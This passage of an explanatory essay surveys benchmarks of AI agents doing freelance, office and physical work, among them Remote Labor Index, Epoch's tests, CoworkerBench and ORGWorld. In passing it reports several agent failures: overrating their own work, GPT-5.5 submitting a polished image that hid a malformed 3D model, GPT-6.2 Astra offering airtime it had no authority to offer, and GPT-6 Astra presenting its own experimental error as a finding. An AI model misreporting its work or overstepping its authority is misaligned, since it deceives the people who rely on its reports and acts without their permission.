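Hashim chose his own tasks and judged the results himself. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a less personal test built from 240 projects, mostly collected from freelancers who had already done the work for clients. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, product design, video and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

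For each project, the agent receives the client's brief and files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main measure, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's, and a nearly finished project counts as a failure.

| Reported | Agent | Automation rate |
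|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 in Cowork | 4.2% |
| Summer 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The 2.5 percent that Manus achieved amounts to six projects, together worth $1,720, or 1.2 percent of the total value of about $144,000. Evaluators found poor quality in 46 percent of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 36 percent and corrupted files in 18 percent. One kind of failure was delivering an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. The agents did best at jobs such as sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

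GPT-5 completed 1.7 percent of the projects from a command line and 0.8 percent through the screen. This twofold difference amounts to only about two projects.

By summer 2026, the people running the test had combined the two methods. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes running the models in Claude Code and Codex with an added tool for taking screenshots and clicking. Each agent had a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it. The Center added this step because agents tended to overrate their own work, much as Ivanov and colleagues had found.

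A better set-up therefore partly explains the rise from 2.5 percent, and the later scores come from coding agents that could also see a screen. The latest jump is harder to explain. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21. Anthropic calls Fable 5.2 its best model for design in 3D, hardware and motion, and its score on a chart-reading test rose from 44.8 to 73.4 percent. Much of the freelance work is visual, so better vision and design skills probably explain some of the difference.

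A score of 41.3 percent is strong for agents that began as tools for programmers, but a client would still reject nearly three in five projects, and another model can't yet be trusted to identify them. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge that accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive AI-generated picture of a redesigned bathroom. The actual 3D model was malformed, but a judge had to open it in the right program to find out.

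The Center also found that a project's length did little to predict whether an agent would succeed. The agents could not transcribe music, which a professional can sometimes do quickly, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Time horizons measured on software tasks are therefore a poor guide to how well agents will do this kind of work.

Mazeika and colleagues also left out jobs that were hard to test, including tutoring and project management. Those jobs require working with clients or colleagues throughout, so even a perfect score on the index wouldn't show that agents could do all remote work.

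### When the work is for colleagues

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and held them to the same standards as employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch counts that as a failure because somebody still has to find and fix the rest.

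The models were better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work. Their work became fully acceptable on one task, making a basic chart. Fable 5.1 could usually do this correctly on the first try, so Epoch removed the task from the test and now partly automates it.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November follow-up met the employee standard. Epoch is a small research organisation with high standards for its publications, so a company that needs routine sales reports might well be satisfied sooner.

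Tax work shows how an answer can be correct but incomplete. In one of the 50 tax assignments in Surge AI's test *DAYJOB* (2026), a woman who moved out of her condo in August 2024 wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. Homeowners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax if they lived in the property for at least two of the five years before the sale. An agent correctly said that either date would qualify, but it didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. A good accountant would have told her this without being asked, because she would need to know it if the sale fell through.

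OpenAI has argued that a better coding agent is also a better agent for other knowledge work. The evidence that the two abilities are closely connected is mixed. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a set of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and biology, but found it bad at software engineering. An agent may need to code well enough to use files and programs, but beyond that, other skills may matter more.

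*CoworkerBench* (2026) tests one of those other skills. It distinguishes a task's technical difficulty from its organisational difficulty, which comes from the other people involved, and its own tasks are technically easy. It cites a review by Barres and colleagues in which fewer than a quarter of 522 prominent benchmarks claimed to test anything organisational.

In one of these tasks, the agent is a television programming director, and a network broadcast is about to displace a local show. An advertiser replies as if the slot were available. GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, passed this task in one of three runs. In the other two, it offered the advertiser airtime it had no authority to offer. The message was easy to write, but the agent also had to know who could decide whether to offer the airtime.

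Results on longer simulations vary widely between models. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of simulated nine-hour workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 percent, while 13 of the 18 models tested completed less than 20 percent. A company's experience with office agents could therefore depend heavily on which model it can afford.

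In August, the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026) called it unclear whether an agent could handle a task outside the office, organising a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, including the invitations, replies, food and cake. Every part seemed possible, but there was no documented example, and setting up the agent might take more trouble and money than anyone would want to spend on a child's party. The newsletter considered organising a wedding for 100 guests clearly still far off because agents' reliability and judgement were weak.

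### Mollick's objection

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about using AI at work, raised a different problem in June 2026. He said these tools treat the final product as all that matters, but in much knowledge work the research and failed attempts matter too.

Programmers can often forget about the versions that didn't work once they have one that does. But when an analyst recommends that a company buy one of its suppliers, the board will want to know which others the analyst considered and why they were worse. The analyst may also have learned something from the rejected options that is useful a year later. An agent that delivers only a polished recommendation leaves out much of this.

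Willison notes that Mollick's guide to choosing an AI was all about chatbots in 2025, but by July 2026 it mostly covered agents that can do many hours of work in one go. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Mollick called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" in November, after giving it jobs that included starting a business and doing original academic research.

In Epoch's test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. The conclusion would have misled a reader who didn't check how the experiment was run.

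One reply is that the training targets are to blame, and companies can change them. The explanation Ivanov and colleagues give for overconfidence suggests this. Training that rewards only a working result gives no credit for a useful record of what failed. A company could instead reward agents for keeping good notes, admitting doubt and explaining why they dropped an approach, although these are harder to score than a test result.

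*OfficeTown* (2026) offers some support for this reply. It simulates organisations in which professionals give work to AI assistants, review it and ask for revisions, and in which earlier decisions affect later work. Models trained on data from these simulations did better on outside benchmarks, so some of their weakness at office work seems to come from a lack of suitable practice. But if those benchmarks also grade only the final product, the improvement doesn't answer Mollick's objection. The same is true of high scores on the Remote Labor Index and AutomationBench.

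The harness already saves an agent's commands and their output, so a user can ask the agent which approaches failed. This helps if the record is complete and the user knows enough to check it. Compaction can remove parts of the record from the model's context, and an agent that wrongly reports success may also give a misleading account of what it did.

Training agents better also can't replace what people learn by doing the work themselves. If a junior analyst understands an industry only after writing three bad drafts, an agent that writes the fourth draft immediately saves time but leaves the analyst knowing less. Whether that matters depends on the job, since few people need to learn anything from a task like renaming 300 files.

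### Work that code does not reach

Some software has no API and accepts no commands, so an agent has to see the screen and click. This requires multimodal skill, but this limit is shrinking the fastest. OpenAI promotes GPT-6 Astra for filling in online forms and updating customer records. On OSWorld 2.1, a newer version of the long desktop test, Fable 5.2 earned 89.3 percent of the available credit on tasks that work offline.

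Live conversation also needs multimodal skill. In a sales call or tutoring session, an assistant has to hear hesitation and respond at the right moment. A coding agent can prepare notes beforehand and write a summary afterwards, but it has no time during the conversation to write a script, run it and fix the errors. Much other work with people happens through email and chat, where a text model has all the words it needs. The problem in the television task was authority, which better hearing or vision wouldn't have fixed.

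Physical work requires vision, control of movement, and a machine that can move. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three quarters of physical job tasks in the US, though mostly in limited settings. Driving and warehouse work are highly exposed to automation by robots, while nursing and general repairs are not. Models are getting better at controlling robots, and Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on a simulated robotics test, compared with 27.6 percent for Fable 5.1. Cost is an even bigger obstacle, because robots are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3 percent of job tasks, and a better model doesn't make the robot itself cheap.

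Judging work by taste requires multimodal skill only when the work is something to look at or listen to. An editor needs taste to decide which paragraph to cut, but not vision. Even for visual work, being able to see isn't enough. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style, but the model still produced a graph with too much information, while a human designer made a clean, simple chart.

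Taste is also hard to turn into a checklist. Mazeika and colleagues found in early trials that a design could meet every listed requirement and still fall short of professional standards, so they asked people to judge the whole result instead.
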